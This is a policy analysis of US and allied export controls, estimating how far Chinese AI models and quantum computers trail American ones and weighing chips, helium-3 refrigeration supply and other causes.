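The best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by about four to eight months on most broad tests. The controls probably account for a few of those months, but nobody can yet say exactly how many. American companies would have outspent Chinese ones on chips anyway, and part of the lag has other causes. China is much further behind in total computing power, which limits how widely its companies can offer their models more than how good their best model is.

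### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that, through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a shorter lag: the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found the previous October.

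The open-weight lag can differ from China's lag because some open models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The open-weight lag would overstate China's lag if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, and understate it if an American company released the best open model. In April 2026 the two lags were probably close, because Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus.

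Four months is also at the low end of the estimates consistent with the scores. The average gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart. Kimi K2.6 scored between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so it was five to eight months behind. Its score is also uncertain, with a range of 148 to 159 points, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

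The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs, like BIS, to the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. It treated models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as good. If GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving a task, DeepSeek's model would have about a 7 per cent chance.

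*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. The institute had two Chinese models attempt 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on computer networks. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

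AISI summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because on the company network V4 Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it came out.

| Source | Models compared | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American, 2023–2025 | General ability | 7 months on average |
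| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight and best closed, from January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | Hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

### Why the tests disagree

Public tests tend to flatter Chinese models. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that developers could not have trained on, and there the gap was far larger:

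| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | Public | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Not public | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | Not public | 78% | 44% |

*How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of the reason is that a model scoring 96 per cent can't be more than four points behind, however much better its rival is. Developers may also have trained on public questions, deliberately or not.

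Private tests can exaggerate the gap instead. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which, according to the same article, may run the models badly. CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so this objection doesn't apply to its result. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it didn't tune its set-up to them.

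The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. CAISI's trend lines show the gap widening, while an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly steady. AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing. The gap also depends on what is tested. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months on judging photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

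Observers disagreed most about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks, while the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, and most likely six.

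K3 did much worse at hacking. In one test from the British and American institutes' joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it was given 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed the most serious result, running any code it liked on the target, which the American models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes did not estimate how many months behind K3 was.

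A model can therefore lead on one task and trail badly on another. CAISI's eight-month estimate is the best single figure for V4 Pro's lag because it covers five fields and includes unseen questions, but K3 was probably closer to the frontier when it came out.

### Why the gap in computing power is larger

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million worldwide since 2022, so China had roughly a tenth.

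For 2026, the IFP expects a Chinese total of 4.6 million. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 6 million. Both include chips rented abroad. Adding the 16 million or so that the IFP expects American companies to produce in 2026 brings the world total to about 36 million:

4.6 ÷ 36 ≈ 13%

6 ÷ 36 ≈ 17%

American companies could own at most the other 83 to 87 per cent. Their real share is lower, because companies in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia own some of those chips, but it is very likely several times China's.

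The gap between individual models can be larger still. Epoch AI gives these figures for 2025, although it calls all of the training estimates except Kimi's speculative:

| Model | Developer | Release | Operations used in training | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, United States | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, United States | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | September | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 |
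| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | November | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing power for GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Yet Kimi came out less than seven months after an older OpenAI model, o3, had achieved a higher score. xAI used over a hundred times as much computing power as Moonshot and scored only two points higher.

A large gap in computing power can produce a small gap in time because the leader's own computing power grows so fast. Suppose that American developers' effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year. A rival with a tenth as much is then one year behind, whatever the absolute amounts. More generally:

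lag in years = log(leader's computing power ÷ rival's) ÷ log(leader's yearly growth)

At that assumed rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the computing power would be about 14 months behind. Kimi K2 Thinking was only half as far behind. The IFP's estimate from computing power was also about twice the actual lag. A follower can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's experiments.

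National totals are also a poor guide to the computing power behind any one model. American computing power is divided among several leading laboratories, which use much of it to run experiments and serve customers. A Chinese company can put a large part of a small supply into a single training run.

### What Chinese developers have said about shortages

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years, as Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek did in 2024. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Beijing shares the blame for that delay because officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. But DeepSeek would have had less reason to try them if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

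The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the most specific account of recent delays, based on unnamed sources. Moonshot, which prefers to rent its computing power abroad, has released a major model every six months, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person who knows its operations said the company expected the interval to grow to at least 12 months if it lost all its overseas computing power, and that China lacked the spare capacity to replace it. The next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

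Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One source said the new American rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can't explain much of the first delay, because it only took effect on 19 November. The same source partly blamed the delay on American companies' success in blocking distillation. Moonshot has had the same trouble, and has reportedly switched to distilling models from Google and Meta.

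These accounts are useful but not neutral. A company that is behind schedule has reason to blame the US controls, and the sources were anonymous. Moonshot also estimated what would happen if it lost all its overseas chips, but the rule lets it rent up to about 750 H100s without a licence and apply for a licence to rent more.

### Controls or something else?

A shortage of chips is one of several explanations for the lag. Each would leave different evidence:

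| Main cause | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Developers catch up when they get better chips and fall behind when they lose them | Kimi K3 came closest to the frontier, and Moonshot probably used restricted Blackwell chips for it |
| Capital | Developers leave chips unbought because they can't afford them | Chinese buyers pay several times the foreign price for smuggled servers |
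| Talent | Chinese models trail even when trained with as much computing power | Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4 with under a hundredth of it |
| Strategy | Developers choose small, cheap models even when they could train large ones | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.5 each have about three trillion parameters |
| Distillation | Updates slow down soon after American companies block access | Zhipu and Moonshot both report delays |

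Talent looks like the weakest of these explanations. Capital is harder to dismiss, because Chinese companies' willingness to pay high prices for a few chips doesn't show that they would have bought as many as American companies. The largest American cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That boom would have opened a gap in computing power even without controls. Strategy also plays some part, since Beijing held back approval for H200s that Washington was willing to let China buy.

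The past lag doesn't show whether the controls held Chinese AI back. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show whether the lag was smaller before them. Chinese developers also kept using chips they had bought before the bans, so any effect would have appeared gradually.

Economists usually handle this kind of problem by comparing companies that a rule strongly affects with similar ones that it barely affects, before and after it takes effect. The November 2026 rule allows such a comparison. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, some of which train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. If chips are the main constraint, Moonshot's and Alibaba's next flagship models should be delayed more than other developers'.

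Anthropic has accused both companies of distillation, so they are losing that and rented chips at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. The type of release that is delayed could help. Chan expects the blocking of distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and the loss of rented chips to delay flagships, which need a large new pretraining run. Zhipu's record fits the second pattern slightly better, because it released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model, on 23 November while GLM-5.5 was still late. DeepSeek would be a useful comparison, because it has its own chips in China and accounted for very few of the exchanges that Anthropic traced in February. But with so few companies, one failed training run could distort the result.

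Until there is better evidence, the formula for converting computing power into time gives a rough idea of how much the controls have mattered. It predicted a lag of 14 months for a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power. Without the controls, the predicted lag would have been about seven months if Chinese developers had a quarter as much computing power as American ones, and under four months if they had half as much. The controls would then account for 7 to 11 months of the predicted lag. The actual lag was only half the predicted one, so a fair guess is that the controls delayed Chinese developers by half as long, or about four to five months.

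This guess depends on the assumed tenfold growth and on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought, which nobody knows. It also attributes the whole shortfall to the controls, though Beijing's own import restrictions caused part of it. A simpler check is to look at how far China's best models lag behind American ones, which CAISI estimates at about eight months. The controls can't have delayed them by more than that unless China would otherwise have overtaken the United States.

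The lag may grow. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. Chan also expects it to widen in the near term, although he thinks the move to Chinese chips could make the industry harder to cut off later. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because it will show whether Huawei's systems can run reliably for the weeks or months that a large training run takes.

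### What the shortage does beyond the best model

Developers train a model once but need chips every time someone uses it. A country with a seventh of the world's computing power can train a model close to the best and still lack the chips to serve as many customers. That limit matters more as companies run AI agents for hours at a time. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply worldwide, so the controls are not the only reason for such shortages.

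Chinese developers have so far kept their prices low. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These estimates use advertised prices, which can reflect a company's wish to win customers as well as its costs. CAISI compared the cost of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and a similar American model both solved, and found a much smaller difference. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, by up to 53 per cent, and more expensive on the other two, by up to 41 per cent.

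Releasing open weights also lets Chinese companies spread their models abroad without supplying the chips. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia H200s and B200s, and the American company Cursor built a coding model on a Chinese one, according to The Decoder. The controls therefore do little to stop foreigners from using Chinese models. They do more to limit what Chinese companies can earn by running those models for customers. They also leave Chinese chipmakers with little to export while buyers at home wait more than a year for chips.

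A lag of some months may matter less in military use than in business, because a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, without human help beyond the initial access. The network had no active defenders, so a real target would be harder. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the American models used for comparison, which ordinary users can't do.

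A few attacks of this kind need very little computing power, and no plausible export control could prevent them. Running thousands at once, or analysing huge amounts of surveillance data, would take many more chips. The controls are more likely to limit these larger military uses, but the Chinese armed forces could take chips from civilian companies if they considered the work important enough.

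## Do export controls slow Chinese quantum computing?

Export controls have made it harder for Chinese laboratories to buy equipment, but nobody has shown that they delayed a Chinese quantum computer. At the end of 2025, China's best superconducting machines were a little over a year behind Google's in correcting errors. Chinese companies now make the refrigerators that Western governments most wanted to withhold. The supply of helium-3, a rare gas that these refrigerators need, may be a tighter limit.

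### Why codebreaking is the main worry

RSA, a common form of encryption, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to recover them. His method looks for the point at which a sequence starts to repeat. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing each by 15:

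2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 …

The sequence repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2² = 4. The numbers on either side of that 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. RSA typically uses numbers of about 600 digits, and an ordinary computer would take far too long to find where their sequences repeat. A quantum computer can work on a combination of many positions in the sequence and make the wrong answers cancel out.

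Current quantum computers are much too small to break RSA encryption. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that this would take just under a million qubits of realistic quality, running for less than a week. The best machines have about a hundred good qubits. But governments are already worried, because a rival can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has a large enough quantum computer.

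The remedy is to switch to encryption that quantum computers are not known to break. *Quantum Computing's Picks-and-shovels Moment* (Huestis and Akhiezer, 2026) describes a White House order that gives the federal government until the end of 2030 to change how its systems agree on secret keys, and another year to replace digital signatures. Even a short delay to a Chinese machine could therefore be valuable. If China could break RSA in 2032 instead of 2029, it could read much less new government traffic. It could still decrypt traffic it had recorded earlier, though some of those secrets would no longer matter by then.

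### Different designs need different parts

Developers are pursuing several kinds of quantum computer, and no single part is essential to them all:

| Design | What serves as a qubit | Main specialised equipment | American developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | A circuit on a chip | Dilution refrigerators, microwave electronics | IBM, Google, Rigetti |
| Trapped-ion | A charged atom held by electric fields | Lasers, vacuum chambers | IonQ, Quantinuum |
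| Neutral-atom | An uncharged atom held by laser light | Lasers, vacuum chambers | QuEra, Atom Computing |
| Photonic | A particle of light | Optical chips, single-photon detectors, less extreme cooling | PsiQuantum |

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, identified quantum computing parts that few companies make and that allied countries control. Its list, reported in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), includes dilution refrigerators, other cryogenic equipment, control electronics and specially purified silicon. A complete ban on dilution refrigerators would hinder only superconducting machines and some silicon ones, whereas all the most advanced AI chips depend on EUV lithography.

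China also supplies some of the inputs. In the CNAS report *Quantum's Industrial Moment*, Vidal Bustamante and Burke (2026) write that the United States gets most of its thin-film lithium niobate, a material for optical chips, from China. They expect the parts that matter to change as the machines grow. Vidal Bustamante likewise said in ChinaTalk's *The Quantum Industrial Base* that no country controls the supply chain for a machine that could break encryption, because that supply chain does not exist yet.

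### What the United States restricts

The United States first restricted exports to particular Chinese organisations. In November 2021 BIS put the quantum company QuantumCTek and a national laboratory in Hefei on its Entity List. In May 2024 it added 22 more organisations over quantum technology, including the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), which has the country's leading quantum group, and Origin Quantum, which had just built a 72-qubit superconducting computer. MERICS (2024) notes that Origin had used German equipment. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation nearly anything of American origin, and RUSI, a British defence think tank, says BIS usually refuses to grant one.

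The rule of 6 September 2024 applied to all buyers. For complete computers, BIS combined the number of qubits with the error rate of a C-NOT, an operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of another:

| Working, connected qubits | Exporters need a licence if the C-NOT error is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or less |
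| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

These limits are aimed at future machines. Google's Willow chip, with 105 qubits and an error rate of about 0.33 per cent, falls outside them. Quantinuum's Helios, with 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08 per cent, also falls outside them, but it would need a licence if it had two more qubits of the same quality.

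Other governments adopted almost the same numbers without explaining them. Nguyen (2025) argues that these controls depend more on beliefs about what quantum computers might do than on what is technically feasible. The lowest limit, 34 qubits, supports that criticism. A large ordinary server can simulate 34 perfect qubits, because it has to store only 2³⁴ numbers, or about 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. China can therefore do the calculations of a quantum computer that size without importing one.

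The limits on parts probably matter more than those on whole computers, since China builds its own. According to *Classification Details*, a copy of the American control list, exporters need a licence for a cooling system that can remove 600 microwatts of heat at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero for more than 48 hours. The list also covers the stronger pulse tubes, which do the first stage of the cooling. ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* also lists low-temperature chips and the amplifiers that pick up a qubit's faint signal as controlled parts.

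The United States also restricts investment. President Joe Biden signed an order in August 2023 that banned some American investments in Chinese quantum companies and required investors to report others, according to Mint's *How Asia is becoming quantum computing's next battleground*. The Treasury's detailed rule took effect in January 2025 and covers companies that build quantum computers or make critical parts for them, such as dilution refrigerators.

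These companies do not appear to be short of money. Huber (2026), in *China's Quantum Flywheel*, analysed more than 40 investment rounds in the first half of 2026 and counted nearly 30 Chinese companies building quantum computers. European Commission figures for 2025, reported in PYMNTS's *EU Eyes Quantum Takeover Curbs to Protect Strategic Assets* (2026), put public funding at €13.6 billion in China and €5.3 billion in the United States. The American figure is several times the federal government's annual quantum research budget, so these are probably commitments over several years. The investment ban may still have deprived Chinese companies of foreign advice and contacts, which are harder to replace than money.

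### How the controls spread without a treaty

Western governments first tried to agree on quantum controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom. It has 42 members, including Russia, and each can block a change. The European Commission has cited reports that Russia did so, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says the talks were still useful, because governments later turned the quantum controls they had discussed there into national or EU rules.

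The EU's member states made their own commitment in May 2025, and EU export controls on quantum computers took effect on 15 November that year. In a November 2026 paper, Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI counted at least 38 countries with such controls, including the 27 EU members. Most of the countries that make the equipment therefore have controls, but each government still decides which licences to grant.

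### How a dilution refrigerator works

The two states of a superconducting qubit differ by very little energy. Stray heat would often flip the qubit between them at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, but almost never does at a hundredth of a degree.

A pulse tube first cools the equipment to about four degrees above absolute zero by compressing and expanding helium gas. The rest of the cooling depends on a mixture of helium-4, the ordinary kind, and helium-3, which has one neutron fewer. Below about 0.9 degrees, the liquid mixture separates into an upper layer of nearly pure helium-3 and a lower layer of helium-4 with about 6 per cent helium-3 dissolved in it.

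A pump draws helium-3 out of the lower layer, and more crosses from the upper layer to replace it. The crossing absorbs heat, much as evaporating sweat cools skin. The refrigerator then returns the helium-3 to the top and repeats the cycle. Some helium-3 stays dissolved even near absolute zero, so the refrigerator can keep cooling at temperatures where ordinary evaporation has practically stopped.

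A refrigerator's cooling power falls roughly with the square of its temperature, so one that just meets the American limit of 600 microwatts at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero can remove at most about 6 microwatts at a hundredth of a degree. Every wire to the qubits brings in some heat, so a computer with more qubits usually needs a stronger refrigerator. Breakdowns also cause long delays. Zachary Yerushalmi, a co-host of the ChinaTalk interview, said that cooling a machine from room temperature takes 40 hours, which limits developers to about one test a week.

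### When China lost its suppliers

Three companies, including Bluefors of Finland, dominate the world market for refrigerators used in quantum research, according to War on the Rocks. Oxford Instruments in Britain and Leiden Cryogenics in the Netherlands also made them. Chinese laboratories bought these refrigerators from abroad for years.

Their access ended gradually. The Entity List cut off some important buyers from 2021 and many more in May 2024. The list could also affect European sales, because American law covers foreign machines sold to China if American parts make up more than a quarter of their value, and Bluefors manufactures partly in the United States. From September 2024, American exporters needed a licence to sell the stronger refrigerators to anyone in China, and RUSI says officials refuse these licences by default. The EU-wide control followed 14 months later, although some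 member states had already imposed their own.

Weaker models were under the limit throughout. Bluefors's LD400, a common laboratory model, is rated at 400 microwatts. Under the 2024 thresholds, a Chinese university not on the Entity List could therefore have bought one without a licence, if the seller was willing.

### Did China build an industry in two years?

In its introduction to the interview with Vidal Bustamante, ChinaTalk says the restrictions helped China go from no suppliers of such cooling equipment to more than the rest of the world combined in two years. In its notes to the podcast of the same conversation, it says China went from zero to dominating refrigerator "publications". These are very different achievements, because a supplier has to make refrigerators repeatedly and fix them when they fail, while a university can publish a paper about one that worked once.

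China had at least ten makers by 2026, according to a summary on the website quantum.security. Sellers outside China include the three companies above, Maybell and FormFactor in the United States, Zero Point Cryogenics in Canada, Ulvac Cryogenics in Japan and CryoConcept in France. That makes eight, so the claim may be true as a count of companies. But ten small companies can easily sell fewer refrigerators than Bluefors alone.

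The starting point is less accurate. In 2021, a team at the Institute of Physics in Beijing had already cooled its own refrigerator to about 11 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. The quantum.security summary says the industry took about as long to build as a PhD takes, which suggests four years or more. Two years fairly describes how quickly companies entered the market after 2024, but they could use research already under way.

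Their products are hard to judge on the points that matter most to a buyer:

| Test | Evidence for the Chinese refrigerators | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling power | Origin advertised an early model at 400 microwatts, the same as the LD400; Huber reports later claims to beat foreign machines | Independent measurements of the newer models |
| Reliability | Chinese groups continue to run large superconducting machines | Failure rates over months of use, and which refrigerators those groups rely on |
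| Volume | At least ten makers | Sales figures |

In early 2025, China's government still considered the problem unsolved. Huber writes that the industry ministry included dilution refrigerators among 17 quantum challenges that teams could compete for money to solve. Guo Guoping, who directs a quantum engineering centre in Anhui, has since claimed in Global Times' *EU reportedly shuts China out of quantum procurement* that Chinese quantum equipment offers better performance for the money. He was objecting to European plans to exclude Chinese suppliers, so he had a reason to praise the equipment.

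The controls created customers for these companies. Chen Jie, whose cooling company CSSC Pengli went on the Entity List in 2023, called the list an "Honor Roll" because Chinese orders then surged. WiredGov's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain* (2025), a RUSI commentary, also concludes that the controls sped up local production. China has had more success replacing these imports than making advanced AI chips, probably because a laboratory may need only a few refrigerators and can use hand-built ones.

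### Helium-3 is harder to replace

Chinese engineers can learn to build a refrigerator, but they still need helium-3 to fill it. Natural helium contains almost none. Nearly all the supply comes from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that countries make for thermonuclear weapons and that also builds up in some reactors. Half of any stock of tritium decays into helium-3 every 12.3 years, and nobody can speed this up. A kilogram of tritium therefore produces this much in its first year:

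1,000 g × (1 − 2^(−1/12.3)) ≈ 55 g of helium-3, or about 410 litres of gas

A medium-sized refrigerator uses roughly 20 litres of helium-3, and larger ones need more. A kilogram of tritium produces enough in a year to fill about 20 medium-sized refrigerators. The gas circulates in a closed loop and lasts for years if it does not leak, so a developer needs it mainly for new refrigerators. A shortage would hardly stop China from running its existing machines, but it could prevent the country from building hundreds more.

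The United States only partly controls the supply of helium-3. International rules on dual-use nuclear goods already cover it, and the United States and Russia are among the main sources, but Russia has little reason to support American controls. China has nuclear weapons and two heavy-water reactors that produce tritium, but it does not publish how much helium-3 it recovers, so outsiders cannot tell how many refrigerators it could fill.

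American developers compete for the same gas. Vidal Bustamante and Burke describe it as scarce, expensive and tightly regulated, and want the government to recycle it and keep a reserve. Researchers are looking for ways to cool without it. In January 2024 a team based mainly in China reported in *Nature* that a magnetic cobalt compound had cooled itself to 94 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. That is still several times the temperature most superconducting qubits need.

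### How Chinese machines compare with American ones

Official and expert assessments of China's position differ. USCC's *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025), from a commission that advises Congress on China, says the United States still leads in most quantum research. Vidal Bustamante and Burke consider China close to parity in quantum computing. Results that the developers have published allow a more exact comparison:

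| Machine | Design | Qubits | Error in two-qubit operations | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow (Google, 2024) | Superconducting | 105 | 0.33% | Errors fell by a factor of 2.14 with each increase in size |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 (USTC, 2025) | Superconducting | 105 | 0.38% | A factor of 1.40, on the later version 3.2 |
| Helios (Quantinuum, 2025) | Trapped-ion | 98 | 0.08% | 48 error-corrected qubits |

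Qubit count alone is a poor measure of a quantum computer's ability. China Telecom announced a 504-qubit machine in December 2024, and IBM had built a chip with 1,121 a year earlier, but neither could do what Willow did. Error rates matter more because a calculation has many steps. The chance of completing 1,000 operations without a mistake is under 4 per cent at an error rate of 0.33 per cent, and about 45 per cent at an error rate of 0.08 per cent. Breaking RSA takes billions of operations, so no physical qubit is likely to be accurate enough without error correction.

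Google and USTC both correct errors by spreading one "logical" qubit over a square grid of physical ones. Extra qubits compare neighbours and reveal errors without disturbing the stored information. A larger grid can correct more errors but also has more qubits that can go wrong, so enlarging it helps only if the physical qubits are good enough. Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in December 2024 that they had passed this threshold. The logical qubit's error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time they enlarged the grid, from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 and then to 7 by 7. USTC's researchers published the same kind of result in *Physical Review Letters* a year later, with a factor of 1.40.

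The gap between 2.14 and 1.40 is more important than it looks. Willow's largest grid had an error rate of about 0.14 per cent per cycle. Reducing that to one in a million means dividing it by about 1,430. A grid with sides of length *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits, so if both machines started from Willow's error rate they would need:

Factor of 2.14: 10 more increases, a grid of 27 by 27, and 1,457 physical qubits

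Factor of 1.40: 22 more increases, a grid of 51 by 51, and 5,201 physical qubits

On this assumption, USTC would need over three and a half times as many physical qubits for each good logical qubit. It had therefore not yet matched Google's 2024 result, which put it more than a year behind Google in practice.

China's position in other designs is less clear. Physicists at Tsinghua University trapped 512 ions in 2024 and used 300 of them to simulate a magnetic material, but their device could not run general programs as Helios can. In 2025 a USTC team arranged 2,024 neutral atoms into a chosen pattern and researchers at the California Institute of Technology held 6,100, but holding atoms in place is only a first step towards computing with them.

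### Can anyone show a delay?

RUSI says the controls disrupted Chinese access to hardware and talent. A laboratory that had to wait for a Chinese-made refrigerator very likely lost some months. But there is no well-documented case of a Chinese quantum computer missing its planned completion date because of the controls, whereas there is for AI models.

The published milestones do not show a growing lag either. Google claimed in October 2019 that a 53-qubit chip had beaten ordinary computers at an artificial task. USTC reported completing a somewhat harder version of the task 20 months later, in June 2021, before the first quantum companies went on the Entity List. The lag in error correction was closer to 12 months, although USTC's result was weaker. The controls may not have had their full effect yet, because laboratories kept using refrigerators they had imported earlier.

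Comparing designs could provide better evidence. If the refrigerator controls are working, Chinese superconducting groups should fall further behind their American rivals than Chinese neutral-atom groups fall behind theirs. Huber reports a boom in Chinese neutral-atom companies, as one would expect if developers were avoiding refrigerators. But investors in the United States and Europe have also become keener on neutral atoms, so the boom may have nothing to do with the controls.

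Export controls have probably delayed Chinese quantum computing by only months so far, if at all. The effect may be larger if useful machines need hundreds of refrigerators and China cannot get the helium-3 for them, but there may be almost no effect if a design that doesn't need these refrigerators works better.

### What the controls cost the countries that apply them

The quantum industry is small and unusually international. Goldstuck's *Quantum industry faces cross-border puzzle* reports a survey of 160 quantum companies in which 90 per cent relied on foreign suppliers and 74 per cent sold abroad. Even companies with fewer than ten employees typically bought from several countries. Export controls meant for China therefore affect a great deal of trade between allies.

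The American rule initially required licences for almost every destination, including Britain, Canada and Australia. A government that adopts equivalent controls can qualify for an exception, according to National Law Review's *Quantum Computing Is Here — and So Are Compliance Risks for Government Contractors* (2026). This gave allies a reason to copy the American list, but smaller suppliers still have to work out which rules cover each product.

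Foreign researchers were another problem, because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. American laboratories employ many Chinese scientists, and requiring a licence for each could have emptied some teams. BIS instead gave employers a general licence, but they must report annually on what these employees can see and within 30 days when one leaves. BIS thus decided that losing the researchers would do more harm than letting some knowledge through.

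Western refrigerator makers have lost Chinese customers and may now face Chinese competitors elsewhere. Vidal Bustamante and Burke say that demand for quantum equipment is already too small to attract much private investment in specialised suppliers, and that Chinese companies are putting pressure on prices. Losing sales in China could leave Western makers with less money to develop the larger cooling systems that future machines will need.

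Nobody has reliably estimated these costs. The European Quantum Industry Consortium has asked the EU for faster licensing and easier exports to South Korea, but Ivezic (2026) notes in *Quantum Export Controls* that the consortium's paper contains no data on how long licences take.

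## Will the United States and its allies keep the controls in place?

The United States will probably keep its main limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to adding more. Newer measures that Washington can trade away in talks with Beijing are most at risk. U.S. allies are reluctant to go further, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few investigators to enforce the rules it already has.

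Strictly speaking, sanctions fatigue means that a government loosens controls because of their cost. People also use the phrase when a government trades a control away in negotiations, or keeps it but hardly enforces it. A president may give up a control that costs his country almost nothing in exchange for something he wants, so lost revenue can't explain every loosening.

### What the controls cost Nvidia and ASML

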